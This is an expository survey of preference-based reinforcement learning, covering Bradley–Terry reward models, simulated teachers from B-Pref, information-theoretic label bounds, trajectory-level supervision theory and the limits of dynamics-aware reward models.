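# Label efficiency in preference-based reinforcement learning and dynamics-aware reward models

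## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by using comparisons between examples of its own behaviour to define the goal. A person watches two short clips, for instance of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to assign a number, the reward, to whatever the program does, and the program then practises to get higher rewards. The approach suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write a formula for it, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a human's.

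Human judgement is the expensive part of learning a reward from comparisons. One choice between two clips carries little information, so training needs hundreds or thousands of choices. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce that number. One is a dynamics-aware reward model, a network that assigns rewards and also learns how the environment responds to actions. Learning those responses takes no human time, and the network may then need fewer choices. The main experiments on this idea date from 2022 to 2024, and most used programs instead of human judges.

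### States, actions and rewards

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated control tasks, and one of its robots, the Walker, can illustrate the basic terms. The Walker is a flat two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. Its state is a list of 18 numbers that determine the position and velocity of every part of the body. An action is a list of six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. The physics engine computes the next state from the current state and action, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The function $f$ is the dynamics of the environment. A transition is one application of $f$, recorded as the state, action and next state. The agent is the program that controls the robot. It chooses actions using a policy, a neural network that maps a state to an action or a probability distribution over actions.

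For the walking task, Tassa and colleagues wrote a reward function $r(s,a)$ that gives between 0 and 1 at each step for an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so its return, the sum of its rewards, lies between 0 and 1,000. A return of 1,000 is usually unattainable, but according to *dm_control* (2020), which describes a later version of the suite, a return below 800 is certainly sub-optimal.

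Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. Most algorithms maximise a discounted return, $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, in which later rewards count for less. With the common choice $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead has 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose we have no reward function for walking, but a teacher can look at two segments $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^0$ (short stretches of recorded states and actions) and report which is better. Each answered comparison is a label. The task is to find a reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ that agrees with the labels.

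The standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined with deep networks. It takes the probability that the teacher prefers a segment to depend exponentially on that segment's summed reward:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)}$$

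The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. A difference of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the clip with the higher sum is preferred, and a difference of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. People may not actually compare clips by adding up rewards, but nearly all the methods in this field assume they do.

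Fitting the reward model is then a classification problem. Write $y_1 = 1, y_0 = 0$ if the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$, the reverse if the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$, and one half each for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one label is

$$L = -\,y_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) - y_0 \log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1).$$

In a simplified example, two segments of Walker behaviour each last four steps. In $\sigma^1$ the robot totters forward, and the current reward model assigns rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which sum to 2.0. In $\sigma^0$ the robot sags, and the rewards are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to 1.0. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11 = 0.73$. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$. For a tie, it is the average of the two, 0.81. Training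 changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all labels, which means widening the gap between the two sums if the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$.

This formula is sensitive to labelling errors. If $\sigma^1$ leads by 10 and the labeller chooses $\sigma^2$ by mistake, the loss is 10, and a single error can distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, whatever the lead. This caps the predicted probability at 95% and reduces the loss from the same error to about 3.

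### The training loop

The reward model and the policy learn together. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for these methods, and the steps below use its settings for the Walker with a budget of 500 labels.

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy and stores every transition in a buffer.
2. Every 20,000 steps the algorithm draws 50 pairs of segments from the buffer, each segment 50 steps long.
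3. The teacher answers the 50 comparisons, and the answers join the earlier ones.
4. The algorithm refits the reward model to the labels collected so far.
5. The agent goes on acting, and a reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy using the predicted rewards in place of true ones. After ten rounds the labels run out and only the policy continues to learn.

Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the labels at the start of training. A reward model trained only on clumsy early behaviour captures part of the goal, and the policy soon reaches situations that no label covers. In the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played the same volley over and over.

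The choice of pairs in step 2 also matters, though less predictably. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models and asked about the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On a four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues found that picking uncertain pairs worked better than picking pairs at random, but picking pairs for variety did not. Shifting questions earlier or later in training, without changing the total, made little difference.

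Step 5 is complicated because the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience and so tolerate a changing reward. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead recomputes the reward of all stored experience each time the reward model is refit, so the agent can reuse old data.

### What people taught with it in 2017

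Earlier work had used preferences on small problems, often with hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues applied the method to tasks of the size that deep reinforcement learning could then handle. They hid the true reward from the agent in eight simulated robotics tasks, including hopping, swimming, running and balancing a pole. With 700 human labels per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 human labels each. On Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the game's score, because the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. On Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, or between half an hour and five hours per task.

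Agents also learned behaviours for which no reward function existed. A one-legged hopper learned to perform backflips from 900 labels, in less than an hour of human time. A running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 labels, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

The method's reputation rests on these figures, which need careful interpretation. Each curve for human labels shows a single run, whereas each curve for computed labels averages three or five. The authors labelled two of the eight robotics tasks and all of the new behaviours. The contractors worked from written guides, and the one for the walking robot told them to prefer the clip in which the body's centre moves further to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. So on the benchmark tasks, people were applying a rule that someone had already written. Even then, human labels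 were between half as useful as computed labels and equally useful on most of the robotics tasks. On the four-legged Ant task, human labels were clearly better, apparently because the guide told labellers to prioritise standing upright.

### Labels and interactions

Label efficiency is how few labels a method needs to reach a given quality of behaviour. It is easily confused with interaction efficiency, which is how few steps in the environment the method needs to reach that quality.

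In the 2017 Atari experiments, the reward model supplied a reward at every step, so a person did not have to watch and score all of the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this reduced the human feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. The agents still played each game for 50 million time steps, because learning a reward from comparisons does not reduce the amount of practice they need.

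Whether it is worth more to save labels or environment steps depends on what each costs. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run took about $25 of computing, and that 5,000 labels took about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. This conclusion applies to a simulator and a minimum-wage labeller. An expert's time costs more, and every step on a physical robot takes real time and wears out the machine.

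Experiments on label efficiency usually hold the number of environment steps fixed. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained the Walker for 500,000 steps whether the teacher answered 50 questions or 1,000. A method that does as well with a tenth of the labels in such a test reduces the number of questions for the teacher, but not the number of steps.

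### Simulated teachers

Testing with people is slow, and the results can't be measured exactly because nobody has access to a person's true reward function. Most experiments therefore use a simulated teacher, a program that computes its answers from a known reward function. The agent sees only the answers, but the experimenter can use the reward function to score the agent's behaviour afterwards.

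The simplest such teacher always picks the segment with the larger true sum. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and built B-Pref around a teacher with adjustable faults. The program first discards a pair if neither segment reaches a minimum true sum. Next it declares a tie if the two sums are close. Otherwise it draws a winner from the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the weighted true reward $\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r(s_t, a_t)$. Here $H$ is the segment length, $\beta$ sets how consistent the teacher is, and $\gamma$ sets how much early steps count. Finally it reverses the answer with probability $\epsilon$. The six standard teachers are a perfect one and five that each have a single fault.

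| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the larger true sum | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ |
| Stoc | Draws at random with Bradley–Terry odds, so it errs mostly on close pairs | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Reverses one answer in ten, on easy and hard pairs alike | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both segments are poor | minimum sum above 0 |
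| Equal | Declares a tie when the sums are close | tie threshold above 0 |
| Myopic | Gives late steps more weight | $\gamma = 0.9$ |

The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves, according to $\delta = \frac{H}{T} R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1$, where $T$ is the episode length and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's current average return. For a Walker with an average return of 600 per episode, a typical 50-step segment has a return of 30, so the threshold is 3. The Myopic teacher gives the first step of a 50-step segment less than 1% of the weight of the last.

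The two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the teachers that give wrong answers. On the four-legged task, Equal and Skip worked better than Oracle. Equal may have done better because Oracle's firm answer on a near tie pushes the reward model to score two almost equally good segments differently.

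Later papers reuse these teachers, sometimes with changes. *RIME* (2024) keeps the definitions of Oracle, Equal and Mistake, but the "skip" teacher of Metcalf and colleagues discards a random tenth of the pairs, regardless of quality, so its results are not comparable with those for the Skip teacher in B-Pref.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for the same method with simulated and human teachers on seven datasets, which helps show how well simulated teachers stand in for people. The average score was 78.6 with the simulated teacher and 75.5 with people, but the drop was larger on one walking dataset, from 108.1 to 90.8. The method learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so the comparison does not cover people who label an agent's behaviour while it learns.

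### Tasks and scores

Studies in this literature repeatedly use locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and manipulation tasks from Meta-World. The locomotion tasks include the Walker, the Cheetah (a two-legged runner whose reward rises with speed up to 10 metres per second) and the Quadruped, which is by far the most complex of the three, with 56 state dimensions and 12 actions. Meta-World has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced the set for research on learning many tasks at once, and its standard measure, as *Meta-World+* (2025) restates it, is the mean success rate. Preference researchers mostly borrow single tasks from it. These tasks are demanding, and B-Pref allowed 10,000 or 20,000 labels for them, compared with 500 to 2,000 for the Control Suite. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still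 fits the Bradley–Terry loss, tests on Meta-World and the Walker, and uses a scripted teacher as the reference, although its method learns from 100 human labels for each of several related tasks.

To compare tasks with different reward scales, researchers divide by what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward. In B-Pref the normalised return is a ratio of average returns, which Lee and colleagues report at the end of training. Metcalf and colleagues take the ratio at each point of training and average:

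$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\text{true reward at } t \text{ when training on the learned reward}}{\text{true reward at } t \text{ when training on the true reward}}$$

Here $T$ counts the steps or episodes of training. This averaged version is the meaning of the term from here on.

Scores can exceed 1 because the denominator comes from a training run on the true reward, which has its own slow start and failures, and because a learned reward can be easier to learn from than the true one. With 1,400 computed labels, Christiano and colleagues' agents did slightly better than agents given the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward also assigns reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. In the experiments of Metcalf and colleagues, some scores on the Quadruped reach 1.3 or 1.4.

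The score also does not measure how good the final policy is. Suppose that an agent trained on the true reward earns 200, 600, 900, 950 and 950 at five checkpoints. One method earns 100, 300, 630, 855 and 950, so it ends level with the reference but has a normalised return of 0.72. Another earns 300, 660, 720, 665 and 665. It ends 30% below the reference, which counts as sub-optimal, yet its normalised return is 0.96. Early progress raises the averaged score, even in experiments meant to measure the value of labels, although it reflects interaction efficiency. When two methods' scores differ, only their learning curves can show whether the higher-scoring method ended with a better policy or just improved sooner.

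## How much one answer can tell

When a teacher compares two segments, the learner receives one of two possible answers. Information theory measures such answers in bits. One bit is the information in the reply to a yes-or-no question when both replies are equally likely beforehand. If the learner expects the first segment to win with probability $p$, the reply carries at most

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

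bits. This quantity, the entropy of the answer, peaks at 1 when $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0.47 when $p = 0.9$. Longer segments do not raise the ceiling. A third permitted answer does, and a teacher who can also declare a tie can convey up to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.

If a teacher gives the wrong answer with probability $q$, whatever the pair, each answer carries at most $1 - h(q)$ bits, where $h$ is the binary entropy function. The Mistake teacher in B-Pref gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, so each of its answers carries at most 0.53 bits. Almost half the information is lost because the learner has no way to identify the wrong answers.

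These ceilings imply a minimum number of labels. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, such as forward speed and torso height, and each weight takes one of 100 levels. There are $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible rewards, and singling out one takes $\log_2 10^{20} = 66.4$ bits. A perfect answer at best halves the number of remaining candidates, so the learner needs at least 67 answers. If each answer is right 90% of the time, it provides at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to about $66.4/0.53 = 125$ answers.

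Both figures are lower bounds. Real pairs of segments seldom split the candidates evenly, and some candidates rank every pair the same way, so no number of answers can separate them. But an agent may behave well even if its estimate of the weights is inexact.

Each label carries at most one bit, so the 500 labels that B-Pref allows for the Walker carry at most 500 bits, less than sixteen 32-bit numbers can hold. An agent that trains on the true reward for 500,000 steps receives 500,000 numbers. The contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that pace a person supplies at most 12 to 20 bits a minute.

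### Which comparisons inform

How close an answer comes to the ceiling depends on the pair. The relevant measure is the mutual information between the unknown reward $R$ and the answer $Y$:

$$I(R;Y) = h(Y) - h(Y \mid R).$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the true reward, which is the teacher's noise. The difference is how much the learner learns about the reward from the answer.

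As an example, suppose the learner has narrowed the Walker's reward to two equally likely candidates, one for speed and one for upright posture.

| Pair of segments | Chance the first wins if speed is the goal | Chance the first wins if posture is the goal | $h(Y)$ | $h(Y \mid R)$ | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and stooped, against slow and upright | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
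| Slightly faster, against slightly more upright | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Two identical segments | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fast and upright, against fallen over | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The learner cannot predict the answer for the identical segments, but the answer is a coin toss under either candidate, so hearing it changes nothing. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) showed that volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions, gives its highest score to a question whose options are all identical, because the rule scores only how evenly balanced the answers are. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) likewise notes that such a question leaves a robot's belief over rewards unchanged. The best pair in the table is one for which each candidate confidently predicts a different answer, and it is also easy for a person to judge.

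To trade speed against posture, the agent must know how much better one segment is than another, as well as which one is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information an answer gives about the gap in summed reward is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the better segment is preferred. This is also the curvature of the cross-entropy loss as a function of the gap, so when $p(1-p)$ is small, quite different gaps fit the labels almost equally well. After $n$ answers on pairs with the same gap, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$.

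| Gap in summed reward | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Answers for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | about 600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 88,000 |

At a gap of 5 the worse segment wins about once in 150 comparisons, and at a gap of 6 about once in 400. Because these wins are so rare, it takes many comparisons to tell the two gaps apart. One answer on such a lopsided pair still shows which segment is better, if the learner did not already know, but gives little information about the size of the gap.

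Comparing a close pair is the best way to measure an uncertain gap, but once the gap is known to be zero, another answer adds no information about it. The value of 0.25 at a gap of zero is therefore consistent with the point about known ties.

### One label for a whole trajectory

The ten-weight example leaves out time. A label covers many steps, and the learner has to work out which steps account for it, which is called credit assignment. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) derived how the number of labels needed grows with the number of steps. They began with a simpler label than a preference, a single score for a whole trajectory.

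In their setting the learner has a fixed set of $n$ trajectories, each $H$ steps long, and cannot collect more. Every step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1. The score $Y$ lies between 0 and $H$ and is correct on average: its expected value equals the sum of the hidden rewards. Ren and Xie also assume that

- the true reward is one of the functions that the learner considers,
- the learner's value functions, which estimate future return, can represent the values that arise during the calculation (approximately, in the general version), and
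- the data cover good behaviour, so that no state and action is more than $C$ times as frequent under the best policy as in the data.

Their algorithm, OPAC, repeats two steps. It first chooses a reward function and a value function together. The reward function has to fit the scores, with error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(Y_i - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\Big)^2,$$

and the value function has to be consistent with that reward and the recorded transitions. Among choices that fit well, OPAC prefers the one under which the current policy looks worst compared with the recorded behaviour. This pessimism guards against actions that look good only because the data rarely include them. OPAC then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated value.

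Ren and Xie proved that, if the function classes are exact, the final policy's return falls short of the best by at most order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best return therefore takes at most order $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. They also proved that every algorithm needs at least order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories for some problems with $C \le 2$, so no algorithm can do better in general.

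This lower bound comes from a problem in which the agent moves along a chain with one state per step, and both available actions lead to the next state. The two actions differ only in their rewards: the better one earns $\Delta/2$ more than 0.5, and the worse one earns $\Delta/2$ less. The recorded actions are random. The score is $H$ with probability equal to the true total reward divided by $H$, and 0 otherwise.

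With 50 steps and $\Delta = 0.1$, switching one action from worse to better raises the true total by 0.1 and the chance of a high score by $0.1/50 = 0.002$. The learner must detect that shift for every step. Estimating it with a standard error of half its size takes about a million trajectories. If the learner instead saw a separate 0-or-1 reward at each step, whose mean equals the true reward for that step, the shift would be 0.1 and about 400 trajectories would be enough.

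The fourth power of $H$ follows from the same reasoning. To lose at most $\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps, the learner must detect differences of about $\varepsilon/H$ per step. Such a difference changes the chance of a high score by $\varepsilon/H^2$. Detecting a shift of size $x$ in a coin's bias takes on the order of $1/x^2$ tosses, so detecting a shift of $\varepsilon/H^2$ takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

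Ren and Xie's proof works by counting information, as in the ten-weight example. With 50 steps and $\Delta = 0.1$, their inequality implies that each score gives at most about 0.002 bits of information about which actions are better. A two-valued label can therefore carry far less than its maximum of one bit when it sums up many small effects.

Much of the difficulty comes from noise in the score. If each score were the exact total, 51 trajectories with suitably varied actions would give 51 equations, enough to solve for every step of the chain. The lower bound applies to learners that must work with any score that is correct on average, including a very coarse one.

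### What a longer horizon costs

Ren and Xie compare their result with an earlier lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for learners that see the reward at every step, and conclude that replacing per-step rewards with one score adds a factor of $H$. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) had already shown that, under suitable conditions, the difference in difficulty between learning from outcome labels and learning from step labels is at most polynomial in the horizon. This challenged the view that outcome labels are inherently harder to learn from.

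Doubling the horizon, say from 50 steps to 100, multiplies the required number of trajectories by 16 if each trajectory gets one score, and by 8 if each step gets a reward. These factors assume that the permitted loss $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. But doubling the horizon also doubles the maximum return, so if $\varepsilon$ is a fixed share of that maximum, it doubles too, and the factors fall to 4 and 2.

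These numbers do not translate directly into label budgets for the Walker, because there the teacher sees only a small part of each episode and the agent keeps collecting data. Short segments make credit assignment easier, but the agent still has to plan over the whole episode, and the theory uses $H$ for both the segment length and the episode length.

Learning can take far more trajectories if the outcome is not a sum. Ren and Xie also consider an all-success objective, which scores a trajectory 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. On the same chain, with one correct action per step, this works like a combination lock. A random trajectory gets every step right with probability $2^{-H}$, and a trajectory with even one wrong step scores 0. Ren and Xie proved that any learner needs on the order of $2^H$ trajectories to get within 1/8 of the best value. Their bound requires more than 260,000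 trajectories for 20 steps and more than $10^{14}$ for 50. So many are needed because each score carries so little information. With 20 steps, a random trajectory's score is almost certain to be 0, and its entropy is about 0.00002 bits.

Sums and all-success objectives are two extremes. To place other objectives between them, Ren and Xie define a coefficient that compares how much two reward functions differ at each step with how much the resulting outcomes differ. If reward functions that differ greatly at individual steps produce nearly the same outcomes, the coefficient is large and the rewards are hard to recover. Ren and Xie use this coefficient and a second one, which measures how well planning preserves differences in reward, to identify a class of objectives for which the number of trajectories needed stays polynomial in $H$.

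### From scores to preferences

Ren and Xie extend OPAC to preferences by replacing the squared error with the Bradley–Terry loss. The teacher compares two whole trajectories, with consistency $\beta$ as in B-Pref. They prove an upper bound with the same leading factor, $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison model.

These constants can be very large. One of them multiplies the number of trajectories by $1 + 1/\alpha$, where

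$$\alpha = \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,p(1-p)$$

and $p$ is the chance that the better trajectory wins at the largest possible gap, $H$. With $\beta = 1$ and only 10 steps, the multiplier is about 44,000. A less consistent teacher makes $p(1-p)$ larger but $\beta^2$ smaller, and for every value of $\beta$ the multiplier is at least about $4.5H^2$. Ren and Xie treat the comparison model as fixed when they describe the dependence on the horizon as unchanged. If the horizon varies, their guarantee for preferences grows at least as fast as $H^6$.

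Their lower bound, by contrast, covers only scalar scores and does not automatically extend to preferences. On the 50-step chain, random trajectories have nearly equal returns. With $\beta = 1$, improving one action changes the probability of a preference between two of them by about 0.025, compared with 0.002 for the 0-or-50 score, so preferences are more informative than scores on that chain. The theory therefore does not establish that preferences need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, although they pose the same problem of dividing credit.

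The dependence on the range of rewards has been a persistent difficulty. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, studied it in bandits, where the learner chooses among options and no choice affects later ones. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, the gap can reach 10, and $1/(p(1-p))$ exceeds 22,000. Many earlier bounds on the learner's total loss include this number as a factor. Ben Yahmed and colleagues confined it to a term that matters less as learning goes on. Their main term instead uses the value of $p(1-p)$ at the best option, which is not small because a good learner ends up comparing options that are all close to the best. They conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct rewards in this setting. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) addresses the same problem through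 how the learner explores.

### Learning online

In most preference-based reinforcement learning the agent gathers its own data, so it must also explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that needs order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, multiplied by a measure of how varied the environment's states and actions are. This bound assumes the total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In Ren and Xie's units it becomes $H^5/\varepsilon^2$, a higher power of $H$ than the earlier $H^4$. The same rate holds for preferences, up to a constant that depends on the teacher's consistency.

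Chen and colleagues' algorithm chooses the reward and value functions jointly, favouring optimistic combinations so that the agent tries promising behaviour. They also found that if the algorithm instead fits the reward first and only then adds optimism to the values, a mistaken reward can trap the agent in regions where it learns nothing new. In the worst case, the agent never finds a good policy. The usual training loop also fits the reward model separately, which is one reason these guarantees do not cover it.

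*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) studies environments in which rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the state and action. In each round, the algorithm separately estimates the reward from past preferences and the dynamics from past transitions. It adds random noise to the estimated reward, with more noise where there is less data. It then plans two policies, runs both and receives one binary label. The paper proves that the average loss per round tends to zero, so one bit per round is eventually enough to approach the best policy.

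The guaranteed rate can be very slow. It depends on $b = 1 + 2\nu/d$, where $\nu$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of state and action dimensions. After $K$ rounds, the bound on the average loss shrinks as $K^{-(b-1)^2/(2b(b+1))}$. At $b = 2$ the exponent is −1/12, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many labels. With the Walker's 24 dimensions and $\nu = 2.5$, it takes about $2^{123}$ times as many. The bound also includes the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ for gaps up to $H$, which is about 22,000 for 10 steps. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether the rate can be improved to the best possible one. Their theorem shows that learning succeeds in the long run, but it gives no useful estimate of how many labels a simulated robot needs.

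Other work changes where labels come from or which comparisons are labeled. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on regret that scale alike when several teachers deviate from the true preferences by a limited total amount. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use experimental design to pick informative comparisons in batches. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, starts from recorded preferences, samples plausible rewards and dynamics together, and proves bounds on the loss of the resulting policy.

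### Why known dynamics are not enough

The lower bounds show that in some problems, what a dynamics-aware reward model learns about the environment cannot reduce the number of labels needed. On Ren and Xie's chain, each action leads to the next state with certainty. A learner that knew this from the start would need just as many scores, because the dynamics contain no information about which action is better. The same holds for the all-success objective.

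Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for an even shorter problem. Their environments have two steps and known transitions, and $d$ numbers determine the reward. An existing algorithm that observes the reward at each step needs at most order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. If algorithms observe only the total reward for each episode, any that reliably gets within 0.1 of the best return needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $d$.

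These are worst cases, and a learner may need fewer labels when the reward has some connection to the dynamics. The Walker's reward, for example, depends only on the state. A learner that assumes rewards depend on where actions lead can treat two actions as equally good if they lead to the same next state, without asking the teacher. This assumption is false on the chain, where both actions lead to the same state but earn different rewards. A reward model that relied on it could not learn the chain's reward from any number of labels.

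Information about the dynamics can reduce the number of bits the learner needs, although each answer still provides at most one bit. Suppose recorded behaviour showed that seven of the ten features in the earlier example always change in proportion to the other three. Only three combined weights would then affect any comparison. With 100 levels for each weight, there would be a million candidates, and the minimum would fall from 67 perfect answers to 20, or from about 125 answers to 38 if each is right 90% of the time. This reduction lasts only as long as the features keep changing together in the new situations the agent reaches.

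## What the answers leave undetermined

Credit assignment can go wrong even in a segment of three steps. Suppose a robot arm is learning to lift a cup. In one segment, the arm reaches the cup, grips it and lifts it. In the other, the arm stands still, and every step has a reward of 0. The teacher prefers the first segment. A reward model that assigns 0, 0 and 1 to the three steps of that segment predicts the teacher's choice with probability 0.73, and so does a model that assigns 1, 0 and 0. The two models therefore have the same loss, as does any model whose rewards for the three steps add up to 1.

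The two models can train very different policies. Assume that drawing the hand back has a reward of 0 under both, and that a lifted cup stays up and earns nothing more. With rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the agent has to lift the cup to earn anything. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, it can earn 10 over 20 steps by repeatedly moving its hand to the cup and drawing back. The agent never lifts the cup, because that would end these rewards.

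One more label can correct this mistake. If the teacher prefers "reach, grip, lift" to "reach, draw back, reach", the second model is wrong, because it gives the preferred segment a total reward of 1 and the other a total of 2. More labels help as long as the compared segments contain the steps on which the models disagree. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that when labels are scarce, the choice among reward functions that fit them is arbitrary. A reward function can give the right total for every labelled segment but the wrong rewards for single steps, and the errors show when the agent does something new. Their method uses the attention weights of a world model to divide the credit among the steps.

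### Changes that cancel out

Some errors remain no matter how many labels of the usual kind are collected. If every segment has 50 steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward of each step raises both segments' reward sums by $50c$ and leaves their difference unchanged. This is harmless on the Walker because every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the constant adds the same amount to every return.

The constant matters when episodes can end early. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal three steps away. Going straight there returns −3, and wandering for 100 steps returns −100. If we add 2 to every step's reward, the returns become 3 and 100, so the best policy now avoids the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in its own experiments and suggests that it may partly explain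 why researchers so often force all episodes to the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes a partial fix, which is to pad each finished episode with dummy steps whose reward is fixed at 0. Some segments then contain fewer real steps than others, so the constant no longer cancels.

Potential-based shaping is a subtler change. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replace the reward by

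$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the added terms over a segment from $s_0$ to $s_k$ sum to $\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the potentials in between cancel. If two segments share a start state and an end state, shaping adds the same amount to both. Labels can therefore reveal shaping only when the two segments differ in their start or end state.

Shaping does little harm to the final policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) builds on a 1999 proof that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, if terminal states have a potential of 0. In the cup example, the rewards 1, 0, 0 are a shaped version of 0, 0, 1, with a potential of 1 while the hand is at the cup or gripping it and 0 otherwise. Complete shaping would also subtract 1 for drawing the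 hand back, and 1 if the episode ended with the hand still waiting at the cup. Moving in and out would then give no net reward, and lifting would again be the best choice. The harmful reward model lacks these penalties, and the first label gives no evidence about them because neither segment contains those steps.

### What unlimited labels would settle

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what a learner cannot determine even from infinitely many labels. They considered environments with finitely many states and actions, and teachers who judge by discounted sums of reward.

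| Teacher | Behaviour compared | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Errs at Bradley–Terry rates | Segments of every length | Rewards of transitions that cannot happen |
| Errs at Bradley–Terry rates | Whole trajectories from a starting state | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of transitions the agent cannot reach |
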